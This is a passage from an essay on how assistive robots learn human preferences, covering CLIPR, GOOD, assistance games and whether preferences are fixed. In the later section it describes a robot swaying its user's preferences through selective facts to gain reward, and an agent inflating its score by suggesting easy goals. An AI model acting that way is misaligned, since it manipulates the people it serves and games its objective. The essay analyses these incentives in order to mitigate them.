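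Claude Opus 4.6 played one invented user for each task, with instructions never to add preferences of its own. Hyk and Saisubramanian therefore also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen habits. CLIPR made the right choice 84 per cent of the time in situations like those it had asked about, compared with 70 per cent for GATE and 61 per cent for CIPHER. In less familiar situations, with new objects or social settings, CLIPR was right 87 per cent of the time, GATE 85 per cent and CIPHER 81 per cent, and CLIPR's lead over GATE was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

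This is good evidence that a short conversation can reveal much of what someone wants in a kitchen. How much the conversation added is less clear, because the study with people did not include a generic guess for comparison. All three systems did better in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the unfamiliar ones may have been easier, and a generic guess might have done well there too.

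A model can spare Ana many questions, but most of what it learns about her in particular still comes from her. If she says "I'm on a diet, but I do like sweet things", CLIPR can infer that she would choose fruit over crisps, but without that sentence it would have to guess.

### People who have not made up their minds

Every simulated user in these studies had a written list of preferences before the first question, which real people may not have. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistance game, the usual formal model of a robot helping a person. The person's preferences are a quantity θ that only the person observes. The robot starts out uncertain about θ and infers it from what the person does and says. In the best-known version, θ never changes. Ana would then know exactly what she wants and only have to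 convey it, so all the difficulty would be on the robot's side.

There is a good argument that people do not have a complete reward function in mind. Ana can picture an ordinary morning, a day full of calls, or a visit from her mother, and she has fairly clear wishes for each. But each picture leaves things out, and she has never combined them into one reward function that covers every situation. Suppose the robot asks what she wants, she replies, "Coffee, as fast as possible," and she says yes when it asks whether she is sure. If she answered from a complete reward function, the robot should take the short way every time. If she was picturing an ordinary morning, her answer summarizes that picture and does not cover days with calls.

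A robot that allows for this would ask the person about situations in which things that usually go together no longer do, such as whether she would still want the fastest coffee if the robot had to roll past her during a job interview. Her new answer may conflict with her first one. Someone then has to combine them, and there may be more than one reasonable way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward function. Here, a complete reward function may not even exist until someone constructs it.

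Not all preferences are vague. Ana may have had her rule about calls for years, and it does no harm to assume that she knows what she wants there. The assumption becomes riskier as the robot gets more capable and puts her in situations she has never thought about.

Ma and colleagues in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT replace the fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, rule out dairy, and name some brands. Their system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals the user might have, drop unlikely ones, and rank the rest by comparing them in pairs.

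In a test of its ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, GOOD was right every time if the correct option was among its candidates. When it had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only a third of the time, about as often as a model that simply answered the question. Ranking possible goals therefore seems much easier than generating the right one, and a good ranking will not help a robot if the right goal, such as one involving phone calls, is not among its candidates.

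This work is less clear about how often people really change their goals. *Humility by Design*, a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, which funded the work, reports that people in the experiments "refined their preferences mid-conversation" and changed course after learning what the agent could do. In the paper, however, language models played the users, following written profiles, and people only rated some of the results. The paper assumes that goals change and cites psychologists for this, including Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people construct preferences when asked about them. The cake example is also ambiguous, because a user whose guest cannot eat dairy probably wanted a dairy-free cake from the start and forgot to mention it. A fixed θ that the user reveals gradually would explain the example just as well.

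The difference affects how a robot should treat a new answer. CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable, so it treats a conflicting answer as a sign that its rules were wrong. It checks new rules against past decisions, which prevents a careless answer from changing the rules but also delays updates when a person changes their mind. Suppose Ana approves 20 healthy snacks while she is on a diet, then gives up the diet and corrects the next five choices. A new rule that allows biscuits fits only five of the 25 decisions, while the old rule fits 20, so CLIPR rejects the new one. Ana would have to correct 20 choices in total before the new rule could pass.

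### When the facts change the preference

The working test assumes that Ana's preferences stay the same as she learns more facts, and often they do. Suppose she keeps the robot out of the study because she thinks her callers can hear its wheels, and the robot tells her, truthfully, that her microphone filters out the noise. If she then drops the rule, it was partly guidance, because she wanted a quiet call and was mistaken about what would disturb it.

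But she might also think it over and realise that she does not want anything moving behind her on camera. She had never separated the movement from the noise because the two always came together. In that case, the robot's fact prompted her to form a preference more than it uncovered an existing one. If the robot had instead mentioned that coffee loses several degrees on the detour, she might have decided that a brief interruption was worth it.

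The robot therefore influences the preferences it is trying to learn, and its objective may reward doing so. On a dry floor, the short way is worth 9.4 before any penalty for interrupting, and the detour is worth 8. Ana's penalty of 5 reduces the short way to 4.4, so the detour is better. If the robot persuades her not to mind the interruption, the short way is worth the full 9.4. A robot that maximises reward under whatever preferences she ends up with therefore gains 1.4 by talking her out of her rule. It can do this without lying, by mentioning the cold coffee and leaving out the camera.

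Ma and colleagues' formal model allows for the same problem. Its reward is the number of current goals the robot satisfies, and the goals can change during the conversation. A robot that maximised this reward could score highly by suggesting many easy goals, such as a napkin, a spoon and a biscuit, and then fulfilling them. GOOD does not train on this reward, so it has no incentive to do this, but a reinforcement learning agent built on the model would.

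Judging the robot by what Ana wanted before the conversation would remove its incentive to sway her, but it would also ignore anything she learned, including that she was wrong about the microphone. A better approach is for the part of the system that informs her to present the same facts whichever way she is leaning, and to get no reward that depends on her answer. The robot could also test how settled her view is by telling her about the cold coffee first on one day and the camera first on another. If her answer changes with the order, she has probably not decided yet, and the robot should do something easy to reverse, such as waiting outside the door, and ask again later.

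A model can predict some of Ana's preferences before she states them, and she does not yet know some of them herself, so it is not literally true that her preferences are "known only to the human". She still has the authority to decide what she wants. If CLIPR predicts that she wants a cold drink and she asks for a hot one, the prediction was wrong, however well it fitted her earlier answers. If she disagrees with a robot about whether the floor is wet, however, someone can settle the question by looking at the floor.
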